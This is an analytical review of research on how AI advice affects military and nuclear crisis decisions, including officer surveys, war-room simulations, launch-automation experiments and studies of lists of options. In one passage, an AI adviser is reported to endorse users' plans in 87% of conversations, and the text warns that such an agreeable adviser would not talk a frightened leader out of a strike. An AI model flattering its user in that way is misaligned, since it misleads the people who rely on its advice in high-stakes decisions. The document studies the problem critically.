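Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, a more senior group that will produce future generals and admirals. In October 2023, each officer rated their trust in nine invented military AI systems. The survey was a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies many features at once to measure how much each one affects the answers. The features included precision, the degree of human control, expected civilian deaths and regulation.

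On a scale from 0 to 1, the officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 for systems that shared control with a human and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. Expected civilian deaths had the largest effect. The highest level lowered trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest. Whether China or Russia also used the system made no clear difference, which is a little surprising because people often justify military AI as a response to competition.

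One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Taken literally, that is algorithm aversion, because no amount of accuracy would be enough. But most officers' trust depended on accuracy.

Lushenko overextends the results by presenting them as evidence about AI in strategic decisions. The officers read about the Army adopting an "AI-enabled military technology" in a large war, and the versions they rated included ground, air and space systems for tasks such as strikes and intelligence collection. None of the officers received a warning or recommendation that they could accept or reject. The effect of civilian deaths on the ratings is also ambiguous, because an officer might think a system is accurate and still rate it low because its use would kill too many people. That rating would reflect a judgement about the harm of acting, which concerns the threshold for action,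 and would be little evidence of whether the officer believes what the machine reports.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, comes closer to real use because it tested a replica of an AI system used for military targeting, in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The personnel showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike could cause a lot of collateral damage. Explanations of the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion.

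This study concerns conventional targeting, but it is the largest of these studies to use military participants, and its results count against the fear that soldiers will approve whatever a screen suggests. A commenter on *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the study by the security specialist Schneier, wondered whether the personnel behaved differently because researchers were watching. The commenter pointed to reports from Gaza that operators had approved targets from Lavender, an Israeli AI system, in as little as 20 seconds.

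Kahn and colleagues think the early reports about Lavender were probably wrong, and that the approvals reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the operators may not have trusted the machine too much, because an operator with no automation bias would have approved the same targets.

### When advice changes nothing

In experiments described by the Australian Army Research Centre, AI inputs made no detectable difference to simulated battlefield decisions. The participants seemed confident enough in what they could see for themselves to resist the AI's influence. A president hearing about missiles on the other side of the world can't see them directly, and so would lack this reason to resist.

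*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found no clear effect on a decision that involved real money. In this civilian study, participants decided in advance how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won £97. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

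| Adviser | Average donation |
|---|---|
| AI | £25.80 |
| Another person | £28.30 |
| None | £30.40 |

The differences are small enough to be chance, though the data are also compatible with the AI lowering donations by up to about £10 compared with no advice. Participants rated the AI as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but this had no visible influence on what they did. A survey that measured only trust, like Lushenko's, would have suggested that the AI had far more influence.

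One reason may be that the AI mostly agreed with people. It endorsed the participant's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. The sums it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. The AI adapted to the person it was advising in these conversations, but when the researchers asked the same model directly how it would split the £97, it gave all of it to charity in all 20 attempts.

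Tao's participants had a very different adviser, which gave one alarming number and one recommendation regardless of what they thought. The questions also differed, because the likelihood of an attack has a right answer that a machine might estimate more accurately, while how much to give to charity depends on a person's values. AI advice might therefore shift beliefs more easily than thresholds, which also depend on values. There is little evidence for this, though, and some against it. In Green and Chen's loan experiment, a risk score seems to have made people less willing to accept a given risk.

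An AI adviser that tends to agree with its user would pose a different danger in a crisis, because it would be unlikely to talk a frightened leader out of a strike. It would also be unlikely to talk a cautious leader into one.

### How people can trust a machine both too much and too little

These results are compatible because over-reliance and aversion happen on different occasions and are not opposite ends of one scale. Automation bias can occur only when the machine is wrong and algorithm aversion only when it is right, so one person can show both on the same day.

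Suppose an officer can't tell when a machine is right, and changes their mind in 30% of the cases where it contradicts them. They will follow 30% of the bad advice and reject 70% of the good. If they become more sceptical and change their mind only 10% of the time, they will follow 10% of the bad advice but reject 90% of the good. Officers can reduce both mistakes only by getting better at telling good advice from bad, as the cadets seem to have done. The cadets had a guide to check the aircraft against and five practice rounds with feedback, but nobody has a comparable guide to an opponent's intentions.

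Expertise also affects which mistakes people make with advice, and how expert they believe they are seems to matter most. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reviews civilian research in which experts tend to discount good advice and novices tend to follow bad advice. Experienced radiologists, for example, are more likely to ignore a correct AI reading, especially if it contradicts their first diagnosis.

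A nuclear crisis could involve both kinds of user. A warning officer who has worked hundreds of shifts might dismiss a correct alarm, and a president who has barely rehearsed might accept a false one from the same software. This extrapolates from hospitals and finance, but it suggests that testing a system only on the officers who operate it could give a misleading picture of how a president would respond.

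People may reject machine advice because evaluating it is tiring, even when they don't distrust it. In an experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, participants made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI whose advice was always sound, and never learned whether they or the AI had been right. Those who considered themselves experts accepted less of the advice as the session went on. The researchers attribute this to the effort of repeatedly comparing the AI's advice with one's own judgement. Officers might tire of a machine's advice in the same way during a crisis that lasted for days.

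### Exposure to failure

In Tao's experiment, 9.1% of the people who had seen the AI fail once followed its advice to strike, compared with 31.4% of those who had not. Tao concludes that operators should train with simulated failures. This fits an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

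This matters for early warning because a system can earn a nearly perfect record without ever showing that it can recognise an attack. If no attack comes for ten years, software that reports "no attack" every day will be right every day. Its users may come to trust it for that record and then trust its first alarm too, although the record is much weaker evidence about the alarm than they might think. Simulated failures would remind them that the alarm could be wrong.

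But Tao's experiment tested this remedy under favourable conditions. Participants had seen the AI give an unreasonably high warning in a low-risk crisis only minutes before the final test, where it made the same mistake. The experiment doesn't show whether the lesson would last for months or carry over to a different kind of failure. Because the groups were small, people who had seen a failure could also have been up to about 13 percentage points more likely to strike than people without an AI, so some of the bias may have remained.

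The final warning was also false, so a participant who had decided to ignore the AI completely would have passed the test. Horowitz and Kahn note that people become more distrustful of a system after it fails, even if it is normally very reliable. Officers who had learned to expect false alarms might therefore be slower to recognise a real attack. To test this, researchers would have to include crises in which the AI is right but the indicators look mild, and count how many people who had seen it fail still followed its advice.

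Training could instead teach people when to trust a particular system. The cadets gave more weight to an adviser labelled as extensively tested, which is a good habit if the label is true. In the experiment, the label was unrelated to the accuracy of the advice. A supplier who exaggerated its testing might therefore mislead the cadets more than members of the public, who ignored the label.

Explanations made the Israeli personnel less averse to the AI, but Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or demanding explanations can encourage misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Showing users the underlying data doesn't fully solve this problem. Tao's participants could see every indicator the AI had supposedly read, and almost a third of those with a reliable AI still struck.

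Designers could also have the AI withhold advice some of the time. Wolczynski and colleagues found that people who considered themselves experts accepted more advice from an AI that did this, while people with less confidence in their expertise tended to accept less. In early-warning software, an officer could easily take the absence of advice to mean that no attack was under way. The software would need to show whether it had found no sign of an attack or had withheld advice because the data were too uncertain.

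## What happened in simulated crises with human players?

Most participants in the experiments on machine advice decided alone, but leaders in a crisis usually talk to advisers first, and their opponent may also have AI. Researchers have started to study both factors by having experienced people play through simulated crises and by asking politicians how they would respond to one.

### The European Leadership Network's workshop

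The European Leadership Network, whose members are past, present and future European leaders, reported in February 2026 on a workshop about bias in nuclear decisions. The participants came from the network's programme for younger leaders and included strategic analysts, former military advisers, behavioural scientists, technology developers and policy professionals from Britain, the EU, North America and Australia.

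The players worked in groups with a "digital twin", the organisers' name for a software model of a nuclear crisis decision. Each group received intelligence updates, debated them and made choices that led towards or away from nuclear escalation. The organisers deliberately included poor information, such as partial satellite images and intercepted messages of unclear origin. Decision-support tools showed probabilities, predictions and warnings on dashboards with graphs and confidence intervals.

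Every group played the same crisis three times. In the first round, players had only diplomatic options, intelligence updates and discussion with one another. In the second, the organisers added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption. In the third, they kept these and added an AI-based system that warned players about points where bias could affect their thinking. The warnings appeared before the group discussed its choice and did not recommend anything.

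Participants concluded that AI changes when people make decisions, which kinds of evidence they weigh and where they set the threshold for action. Several groups imagined people reorganising a meeting around the moment the software delivered its output. Participants also noticed that clear graphics made a prediction look credible even when nobody knew how the software had produced it.

Their evidence on thresholds is weaker. One participant thought that a confident forecast of a low chance of conflict could tempt leaders into riskier strategies. But a leader who takes a step because the software makes it look safer has changed their belief about the risk, and may still be applying the same threshold for action.

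All of this evidence comes from participants' comments rather than measurements. The network did not publish the number of participants or how many groups escalated in each round. It also reported no estimates of the danger from before and after players saw the AI's output, so we cannot tell whether the threshold for action changed. Many of the comments were predictions about how real leaders would behave. The organisers had also asked participants to look for bias, so they were likely to report some.

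Even with good measurements, the fixed order of the rounds would have made the results hard to interpret. If six groups out of ten had escalated in the second round and three in the third, the drop might have come from the bias warnings or from what players learned by facing the same crisis for the third time. Learning could also have hidden harm from the deepfakes in the second round. The organisers could have separated these effects by giving half the groups the warnings in the second round and the other half in the third, with the same disruption in both rounds.

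Comparing the first two rounds does not isolate the effect of AI advice either, because fake videos and cyberattacks come from an opponent, unlike a decision-support system, which a government chooses to use.

The network had tested a prototype with the AI and Cyber Futures Institute between October 2024 and February 2025. Pogrebna, Paul and colleagues (2025) report in *Technological complexity and risk reduction* that experts found it most valuable for modelling how a crisis escalates. They think a larger version could help leaders handle complex crises, and they recommend that nuclear states consider building such models into their decision-making. The brief gives no sample size or data, so it offers little support for such a big recommendation.

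Pogrebna and colleagues describe a digital twin as a model that receives real-time data, which should distinguish it from an ordinary simulation. The workshop's version used a fixed scenario, so it was closer to an ordinary simulation. Pogrebna and colleagues also warn that a government could run such a model with biased assumptions about its opponent and use the result to justify a pre-emptive attack. The KGB's scoring model had similarly biased assumptions about its opponent.

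### Trusting the machine when it agrees

The workshop's most specific claim is that groups trusted the AI selectively. They took output that matched their expectations as confirmation. "It confirmed what we were already thinking," one participant said. When the output contradicted their expectations, they were more likely to set it aside than to explore it. Few groups identified moments when a user would stop to ask what the model assumed or how anyone would notice an error in it.

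Selective trust can push people's estimates further apart even when they read the same material. Suppose one official thinks an attack is 60% likely and another thinks it is 40% likely. Both see two AI reports, one that should multiply the odds of attack by four and one that should divide them by four. The reports cancel out, so neither official should change their estimate. If each accepts only the report that supports their view, the first official's estimate rises to 86% and the second's falls to 14%.

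Some of this behaviour is reasonable, because a report that contradicts strong evidence is a sign that its source may be faulty. Petrov reasoned roughly this way about the five missiles his warning system reported. This justifies discounting an unwelcome report, but not giving extra weight to a welcome one.

The experiments on individuals do not consistently show selective trust. Some of Tao's participants followed a warning that contradicted the other evidence, and people guessing ages from photographs changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted them. The people guessing ages had only just formed an opinion and did not have to defend it to anyone. A group that has reached a conclusion through argument has more to lose by reopening the question, which may be why there was more resistance in the workshop.

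Participants also described an exception, in which people who are unsure of themselves use the system as a crutch. If they are right, the same software could influence a hesitant president much more than a confident one.

### Not knowing what the rival's AI can do

Leaders' beliefs about the other side's AI could also affect a crisis. *Algorithmic Stability* describes two tabletop exercises on this question that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran in early 2023. All 29 players had at least ten years of national security experience.

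The players acted as the leaders of Green State, whose ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike. The organisers randomly divided the players into two groups in separate rooms. Both groups knew that Purple had AI. The informed group received an intelligence estimate of its capabilities, while the uninformed group did not know how far Purple had built AI into its decision-making.

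Purple followed a script that escalated each round. The first round involved only a diplomatic crisis, and each player picked three responses from a list of 24. In the second, Purple fired cruise missiles at Orange's bases and killed four Green advisers. In the third, it attacked Green's satellites, warning radars, airfields and ports with conventional weapons, and threatened to use nuclear weapons if Green struck back.

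The two groups responded to the first crisis in much the same way. Most players combined diplomacy with other kinds of pressure, and the average severity of their choices did not differ significantly between the groups. The groups also did not differ significantly in which parts of Purple's military network they later chose to attack, or in how much nuclear risk they saw in their own military responses.

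The exercises could not test whether AI is inherently escalatory, although CSIS presents this result as evidence that it is not. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so there was no comparison with a rival that had none, and no AI advised the players themselves. The exercises tested only whether uncertainty about a rival's AI changes what experienced people choose.

Even on that narrower question, a null result from 29 people is weak evidence of no effect. If half the players in each group had picked a hard-line response, the measured difference would be zero, but the true difference could still be as large as about 36 percentage points in either direction. The exercises could therefore rule out a very large effect but not a moderate one. Players in the same room also influenced one another, which weakens the evidence further.

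There is some weak evidence that the two groups responded differently. In the first round, the informed group chose the mildest responses 10 times, and the uninformed group chose them 4 times. Responses at the third of six levels made up 36% of the informed group's choices and 60% of the uninformed group's. CSIS interprets these as attempts to find out what Purple could do.

The one statistically significant difference in the third round was that the uninformed group chose more aggressive conventional strikes. They called this "escalating to de-escalate" and hoped that hitting hard would end the fighting early and make up for what they did not know. The informed group preferred limited strikes that left Purple a way out.

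This result could be due to chance or to one persuasive player in one room. CSIS made at least six comparisons between the groups. Even if AI knowledge made no difference, six independent comparisons would have a 26% chance of producing at least one significant result.

If the difference between the groups is real, it is not clear whether it came from players' beliefs or their threshold for action. The uninformed group rated its own harsher strikes about as risky as the informed group rated its own milder ones. The uninformed players may have underestimated Purple's reaction, which would be a difference in belief rather than a greater willingness to take risks.

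In the discussions, players also said they wanted more surveillance aircraft and sensors in the region, but worried that Purple's warning software might mistake these deployments for preparations to attack. The informed group thought this unlikely, because training data on past deployments would include many cases of surveillance and very few of war. That reasoning holds only if Purple's engineers gave the software a realistic base rate for attacks.

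### Threats from an automated launch system

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested a more extreme case, in which a rival lets a computer launch nuclear weapons. Such a computer could change the decisions of leaders on the other side, even though it is not a decision-support system.

In their theory, a threat to attack another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out would invite destruction in return. A computer would carry out the threat anyway, unless its programmers had designed it to take retaliation into account. Handing over the decision therefore makes the threat more believable, just as a driver in a game of chicken can show that he is unable to swerve by throwing his steering wheel out of the car.

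Participants read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and President Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision to launch. In the other, AI would launch automatically if Russia's sensors detected a NATO attack. British and American intelligence confirmed that this system was on.

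The researchers ran the experiment on two samples of the British public and one of members of parliament. Each member of the public was randomly assigned one version, while MPs answered questions about both, in random order. For the second public survey, the researchers removed a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the MPs' average estimates.

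| Effect of automating the threat | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, October 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use seems more likely if NATO intervenes | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | No clear change (38.5% to 39.1%) |
| Less support for intervening | Yes | Not significant | Yes, by about 9 percentage points |
| Accidental nuclear use seems more likely | Yes, by over 13 percentage points | Yes | No clear change (26.3% to 28.2%) |

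The MPs thought Russia was about equally likely to use nuclear weapons in both versions, but they were less willing to fight when a computer was in charge. The survey was sensitive enough to detect a rise of 3.6 percentage points between a vague threat and an explicit one, so it probably didn't miss a large change in belief. Their lower willingness to fight looks more like a change in how much risk they would accept than a change in how likely they thought nuclear use was.

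Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate for an unfamiliar system, partly because nobody can bargain with a computer, and backed down to avoid the worst case. Or they may have thought that voters would more readily forgive them for giving in to an unprecedented machine. The first explanation departs from the simple threshold rule. That rule uses only the average probability, so an uncertain estimate of 39% should lead to the same decision as a confident one. The second explanation changes how much political harm MPs expect from backing down.

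Belief in the threat explains more of the result among the public. In the first survey, the perceived chance that Russia would carry out its threat accounted for just over a quarter of the effect on support for intervening. Fear of an accident might explain some of the rest.

The MPs' shift was also small. The nine-percentage-point figure, about ten MPs, comes from collapsing a seven-point scale into support or no support. On the full scale the shift was 0.18 points. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, call the effects "meaningful but modest". The scenario told participants that the system was on, but Schwartz and Horowitz point out that real governments would struggle to verify such a system and that a state could bluff about having one.

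In this experiment a rival's AI made people more cautious, while in the third round of the CSIS exercises uncertainty about a rival's AI was associated with harsher strikes. This is possibly because the MPs knew exactly what would trigger the AI and could avoid doing it, whereas the uninformed CSIS players did not know what to avoid. Researchers could easily test this guess by telling only some participants what the trigger is.

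### Groups, rank and the machine's estimate

Groupthink, the tendency of a group to settle on a view too early and discourage doubts about it, can keep members from sharing what only they know, which could help the group catch a machine's mistake. It can also make the machine's estimate look better supported than it is.

Suppose the chance of an attack is 10%, and five officers who each judge correctly 70% of the time all say that an attack is under way. If they reached that view independently, the probability rises to 88%. If all five are repeating one AI summary that is also right 70% of the time, it rises to only 21%. A president who heard five officers agree might not know whether they had judged independently or repeated the same summary.

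The same problem arises when four officers repeat a general's view out of deference to rank. European Leadership Network participants noticed that people who spoke confidently or seemed to have technical expertise had more influence in their groups. Objecting felt socially risky once a group had formed a provisional consensus, although many groups did argue. Some participants had seen military or intelligence staff tell leaders what they thought the leaders wanted to hear.

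AI could strengthen either side of such an argument. A general who already believes an attack is coming can use the machine's estimate to end the discussion. A junior analyst who doubts the attack could cite a reassuring estimate, which might be easier than contradicting a superior on personal judgement alone. Because people trust AI selectively, the general would probably have more success.

A shared warning could also lower the threshold for action even if it convinces no one that an attack is coming. Participants thought that leaders fear being remembered as hesitant and that institutions often reward escalation. If everyone in the room has seen the machine's estimate of a 67% chance of attack, a leader who waits and turns out to be wrong will have a lot to explain. The leader might act on a weaker belief than they otherwise would, because missing an attack would now be worse for them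 personally.

One way to limit these effects is to have people write down their own estimates before they see the AI's or hear from the most senior person. A leader could then see how many had reached the same conclusion independently. But advisers on the American emergency call normally just listen, so they might not voice even a well-founded doubt.

Governments also use red teams to attack a plan or an assessment. Britain's Ministry of Defence encouraged the practice in a 2018 handbook, after the official inquiry into the Iraq war criticised groupthink. Such challenges do not always reduce alarm. In 1976, outside experts known as Team B argued that the CIA's estimates of Soviet strength were too low. The CIA revised its estimates, but later evidence showed that Team B had exaggerated several of the threats.

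Software could act as the red team, but if it always argued against the group, its disagreement would not be evidence of whether an attack was likely. The disagreement would be useful only if it prompted people to check something, such as whether two reports came from the same satellite. Red-teaming also takes time, which leaders may have in a regional war but not when missiles are already in the air.

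The bias warnings in the workshop's third round were a lighter version of the same idea. The European Leadership Network asked participants whether the warnings had improved their decisions, but did not publish an answer. Players who set aside unwelcome predictions might do the same with unwelcome warnings about bias.

Warnings could also make people's judgement worse. A reminder to beware of worst-case thinking helps during a false alarm, but in a real attack it could lead a group to dismiss good evidence.

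## Can forecasts and lists of options make a strike easier to choose?

Like a warning about bias, the list of options that software draws up and the numbers it displays beside them can affect a decision without adding any facts about the opponent. The most detailed experiment on lists of nuclear options did not involve AI.

### The smaller strike and the larger one

In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 2,957 American adults how to end a war with Iran. In the scenario, Iran had attacked the United States, and participants could continue the ground war or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to end it quickly. The United States would win either way. The researchers varied how many American troops would die if the ground war continued, from 100 to 40,000, and one version did not mention troop deaths. About half the participants read that the bomb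 would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and the rest read that it would kill 2 million.

Later in the survey, all participants chose again. In the scenario, the military had now found two possible targets in the city, so participants could continue the war, kill 100,000 people or kill 2 million.

| | Saw the 100,000-death strike first | Saw the 2-million-death strike first |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the strike when it was the only one | 31.6% | 27.6% |
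| Given both strikes, chose the smaller | 28.2% | 34.9% |
| Given both strikes, chose the larger | 4.0% | 5.1% |
| Given both strikes, chose either | 32.2% | 40.0% |
| Average civilian deaths per decision, one strike on offer | 32,000 | 552,000 |
| Average civilian deaths per decision, both on offer | 108,000 | 137,000 |

The last two rows are calculations, which multiply the share of people choosing each strike by its death toll.

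Adding the larger strike hardly changed support for nuclear use among people who had already considered the smaller one. The published figures don't show an overall decoy effect, the pattern marketers would have expected, in which a clearly worse option makes another look good. Consistent with a decoy effect, 39 people moved from the ground war to the smaller strike, but 36 moved from the smaller strike back to the ground war, and 45 moved up to the larger strike. Scientific American described the finding as a decoy effect in 2025, before the study was published.

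Adding the smaller strike raised support for using a nuclear weapon from 27.6% to 40.0% among people who had first seen only the larger one. Judging by the published counts, about 890 of them had refused to kill 2 million people, and 169 of those were then willing to kill 100,000, an option one person described as "kind of like a bargain".

Part of this rise needs no psychological explanation. Someone can consistently refuse to kill 2 million people to end a war but accept killing 100,000, and the second question added that option. Comparing the two groups is more revealing, because both ended up with the same three options and differed only in which strike they had seen first. Those who had seen the larger strike first were about eight percentage points more likely to choose a nuclear strike, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

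The prospect of 100,000 deaths may have seemed mild after one of 2 million. Alternatively, people in the other group who had already rejected the smaller strike may have stuck to their answer, which would have kept support in that group down. A third group shown all three options from the start would have helped to separate these explanations, but the study did not include one.

The longer list affected nuclear use and civilian deaths differently, so whether it did harm depends on which measure is used. Among people who saw the larger strike first, nuclear use rose by nearly half, but average civilian deaths fell by three-quarters because most supporters of the larger strike abandoned it. Among the others, nuclear use barely changed, but average deaths more than tripled because 4% chose the larger strike. These averages leave out anything that might follow a first nuclear strike, such as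 retaliation by an ally of the victim, which is a good reason to worry about the number of strikes as well as the number of deaths.

The scenario's emphasis also mattered. When it did not mention American deaths, 13.8% of people chose the smaller strike. More than 20% chose a strike when continuing the war would kill 100 Americans, and support for the smaller strike reached 50% when it would kill 40,000. The rise between 100 and 40,000 deaths reflects a real difference in the stakes. The rise between no mention and 100 deaths looks more like an effect of emphasis, since people die in any ground war. However, the version that did not mention troop deaths ran a month later and drew attention to political tensions at home instead, so the missing deaths were not the only difference.

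People's own views mattered at least as much as the list they were given. Those who held five or more of eight punitive views, such as support for the death penalty, were almost five times as likely to choose a strike as those who held one or none. Republicans were much more willing to strike than Democrats overall, but the difference nearly disappeared among people who were equally punitive. Averages from the public are therefore a poor guide to how a particular president would react to a particular list.

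### What an AI-written list would have to do

Software could have this effect in a real crisis only if its list of options reached the leader. There is no public evidence that this happens, and the most plausible route is indirect, with planners using AI to draft options and officers presenting them. Government promises to keep a human "in the loop" may not cover that use. In his slides *AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), the security scholar Herbert Lin asks whether "in the loop" applies to targeting recommendations or only to the launch decision.

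For software to have a new effect, its list would also have to differ in length, order or wording from the one a human staff would have written. Officers can already offer strikes of increasing size, like the three in the Nuclear Biscuit simulation. Software would probably make the list longer, because it can draft another option with almost no extra work. There is also demand for more options. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026), an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, points to a Pentagon review that aims to give the president more ways to use nuclear weapons in a crisis.

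In the Iran survey, adding a milder strike to the options raised nuclear use, but adding a deadlier one did not. An AI adviser that answers questions could easily supply the milder option. A president who rejects a plan because it would kill 2 million people will naturally ask for something less destructive, and the software will find one. A general could do the same, but might also ask whether the president wants to strike at all.

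The leader would then have to respond as the survey participants did. The participants had no advisers, deadline or responsibility for the result, and they were deciding whether to use a nuclear weapon first in a war they were winning. A president facing a missile warning would instead have to judge whether the attack is real. Kertzer's comparison of officials and the public suggests that experimental effects often carry over from one group to the other, but the survey experiment included only members of the public.

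Finally, the effect would have to persist when leaders know that an AI wrote the list. They might distrust the list, or they might find a limited strike more respectable when the suggestion comes from a source with no career to protect. Researchers could test this by giving all participants the same list and telling half that military staff wrote it and half that an AI did.

A list can also make a strike harder to choose if it includes "don't launch". Weiner told Scientific American that when this option was added, some of the people who would otherwise have picked the strike with the lowest casualties chose not to launch. They may have preferred to hold back all along, but it hadn't occurred to them that they could. Weiner wants any briefing to give that option "equal visual and audio support", which software could do every time.

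*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* similarly recommends that every list of nuclear options include a genuine non-nuclear one. That seems sensible but would not be enough, since the Iran survey always offered the ground war and about three or four people in ten still chose a strike.

### When only one danger has a number

Software can also affect a decision by giving a number for one danger and describing the others only in words. Green and Chen tested this with decisions about loans and pretrial detention. Participants who judged loan applications thought applicants were much less risky after seeing a computer's risk score, but rejected about as many of them.

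To build the scores, the researchers trained software on the records of about 47,000 criminal defendants and 45,000 borrowers. A quarter of participants estimated the risk for 40 people each, and the rest made 30 yes-or-no decisions each. Half of the participants in each group saw the scores, as percentages rounded to the nearest ten.

Their published coefficients also give the threshold in each task.

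| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Loans: perceived risk at which half would reject | 69% | 52% |
| Loans: increase in the odds of rejection per ten points of risk | 1.8 times | 1.9 times |
| Detention: perceived risk at which half would detain | 46% | 45% |
| Detention: increase in the odds of detention per ten points of risk | 1.8 times | 2.4 times |

In the loan task, the threshold for rejecting applicants seems to have fallen. The 69% and 52% figures are uncertain because almost all applicants shown with a score had a perceived risk below 46%. But even at those lower levels, people who saw the score were about twice as likely to reject.

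In the detention task, the score hardly moved the threshold, but it led participants to follow their own risk estimates more closely. It lowered the chance of detention by about six percentage points for a defendant with a perceived risk of 30%, and raised it by about nine points at 60%. Following estimates more closely could be an improvement in a nuclear crisis if the estimates were sound, because officials would be less likely to act on a weak warning and more likely to act on a strong one.

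Green and Chen simulated loan decisions in which the score changed only people's estimates of risk, and rejections fell from 22.2% to 14.9%. When they also included the lower level of risk at which people rejected loans, rejections rose to 23.2%. In the experiment itself, the score made risk estimates more accurate but made decisions slightly worse at separating borrowers who would repay from those who would default. The share of decisions that matched the outcome fell from 72.2% to 70.5%.

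Nobody knows why the two tasks differed. Green and Chen suggest that people already think about risk when deciding whether to detain someone, so the score strengthened an existing habit, whereas in the loan task it introduced a new worry. If they are right, a missile warning is more like the detention task because everyone on the call is already thinking about an attack, but this is a guess based on two experiments.

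Judges, lenders and leaders in a nuclear crisis all have to weigh the chance of a bad outcome against the harm of preventing it, but the software estimates only the chance. A loan score shows how likely an applicant is to default, but not what a family will lose if it is refused a loan to repair its house. A warning display would likewise show the chance of an attack, but probably not the chance that a response would start a needless war.

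The resemblance is weak in other respects. Participants made dozens of small decisions about common events, and they were willing to act at around even odds, far below the near-certainty that launching on a warning calls for. If 2% of officials would launch at a given level of belief, a doubling of the odds like the one in the loan task would raise that share to about 4%. That would be a serious change, but there is no evidence that the doubling would carry over to launch decisions.

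Work on judges gives some idea of how professionals use such numbers. Green and Chen cite an experiment in which 340 judges passed simulated sentences. A risk score made them more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a richer one. The experiment recorded only the sentences, so it can't show whether the score changed the judges' estimates of risk or the level of risk at which they would choose prison. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) found that judges in real pretrial hearings invoked scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. They did so partly to defend themselves against criticism, and leaders who expect an inquiry after a crisis would have the same motive.

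### When imagined wars start to feel likely

Forecasting means estimating how likely an event is. Strategic foresight means imagining what could happen, likely or not, so that leaders are less surprised if it does. Generative AI can do both in one paragraph by writing a detailed scenario and attaching a percentage to it. This mixture is called "synthetic foresight", and readers may mistake a war it imagines for one it predicts.

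Repeated forecasts could make a strike easier to choose. If a model keeps predicting a Chinese nuclear strike in response to American naval movements near Taiwan, planners may start to treat that response as normal and prepare for it. China could then take the preparations as evidence of hostile intent and respond, which would seem to confirm the forecast. The KGB's RYaN reports contributed to a similar cycle in the early 1980s.

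Software could also misread a signal that depends on political context. In June 2025, Iran answered American strikes by firing missiles at a US base in Qatar in a way that avoided casualties. Human analysts could see restraint in this, but a model might classify it only as an attack on an American base and generate a next scenario in which Iran wants a bigger war.

In terms of Bayes' rule, simulated crises mainly risk distorting the base rate, which is how likely a leader thinks an attack is before any alarm. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 simulated crises end in nuclear use. That figure measures how often the model produces such an ending, which could be far from how often real crises end that way. If the simulations persuaded a leader that an attack was more likely to begin with, the leader would believe the next alarm far more readily, even if sensors had detected nothing extra and the leader's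 threshold for action had not changed.

This argument draws on studies of automation bias, past intelligence failures and invented crises, not on experiments that measured leaders' beliefs before and after they saw AI scenarios. Such scenarios could also make leaders more cautious. A president who had read 50 scenarios in which a false alarm led to war might check the next alarm more carefully.

Slovic and Lin focus less on what AI predicts than on the limits of the people who use it. They argue that AI could contribute to a nuclear war even if it launches nothing, recommends no strike and makes no errors. People's feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of deaths, which psychologists call psychic numbing, and their attention fixes on immediate aims such as saving troops. AI would add reports and images faster than anyone could absorb them. In their example, AI correctly detects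 that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official suspects preparations for an attack.

Their main evidence for numbing is the Iran survey, in which 31.6% of people supported a strike that killed 100,000 and 27.6% supported one that killed 2 million. The gap is small partly because roughly 70% of people rejected whichever strike they saw. Someone who would never use a nuclear weapon gives the same answer at any death toll, however strongly they feel about the deaths. The gap was much wider when 40,000 American lives were at stake, with 50% supporting the smaller strike and 35.9% the larger. The higher death toll reduced support in both cases, though by far less than one would hope.

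Slovic and Lin also write that comparison made the smaller strike attractive although many participants had rejected it earlier. This conflates two groups, because the group in which support for nuclear use reached 40% had not been offered the smaller strike before. Their broader point is better supported. Participants had clear casualty figures, with no errors or deception, and many still chose a strike that would kill far more people than it saved. More accurate information from AI would not fix that. A faster flow of information could plausibly make it worse, but their survey did not test this, since it didn't put participants under time pressure or flood them with reports.

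### Could AI broaden a leader's view?

The political scientists Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler argued in 2024 that AI could help leaders in a nuclear crisis understand their opponent. They think its "detached and unemotional analysis" could encourage empathy and leave more room for restraint.

The benefit could be large if the software suggested an innocent explanation that a frightened leader had missed. Suppose a leader thinks an attack is 10% likely and then learns that the opponent has moved its launchers out of their garrisons. The leader assumes that this move is 80% likely if an attack is planned and 10% likely otherwise, so the chance of an attack rises to 47%. The software then lists another explanation, which is that an opponent who fears being attacked would also disperse its launchers. If the leader now thinks the move is 40% likely when no attack is planned, the chance of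 an attack falls to 18%, even though there is no new intelligence about the launchers.

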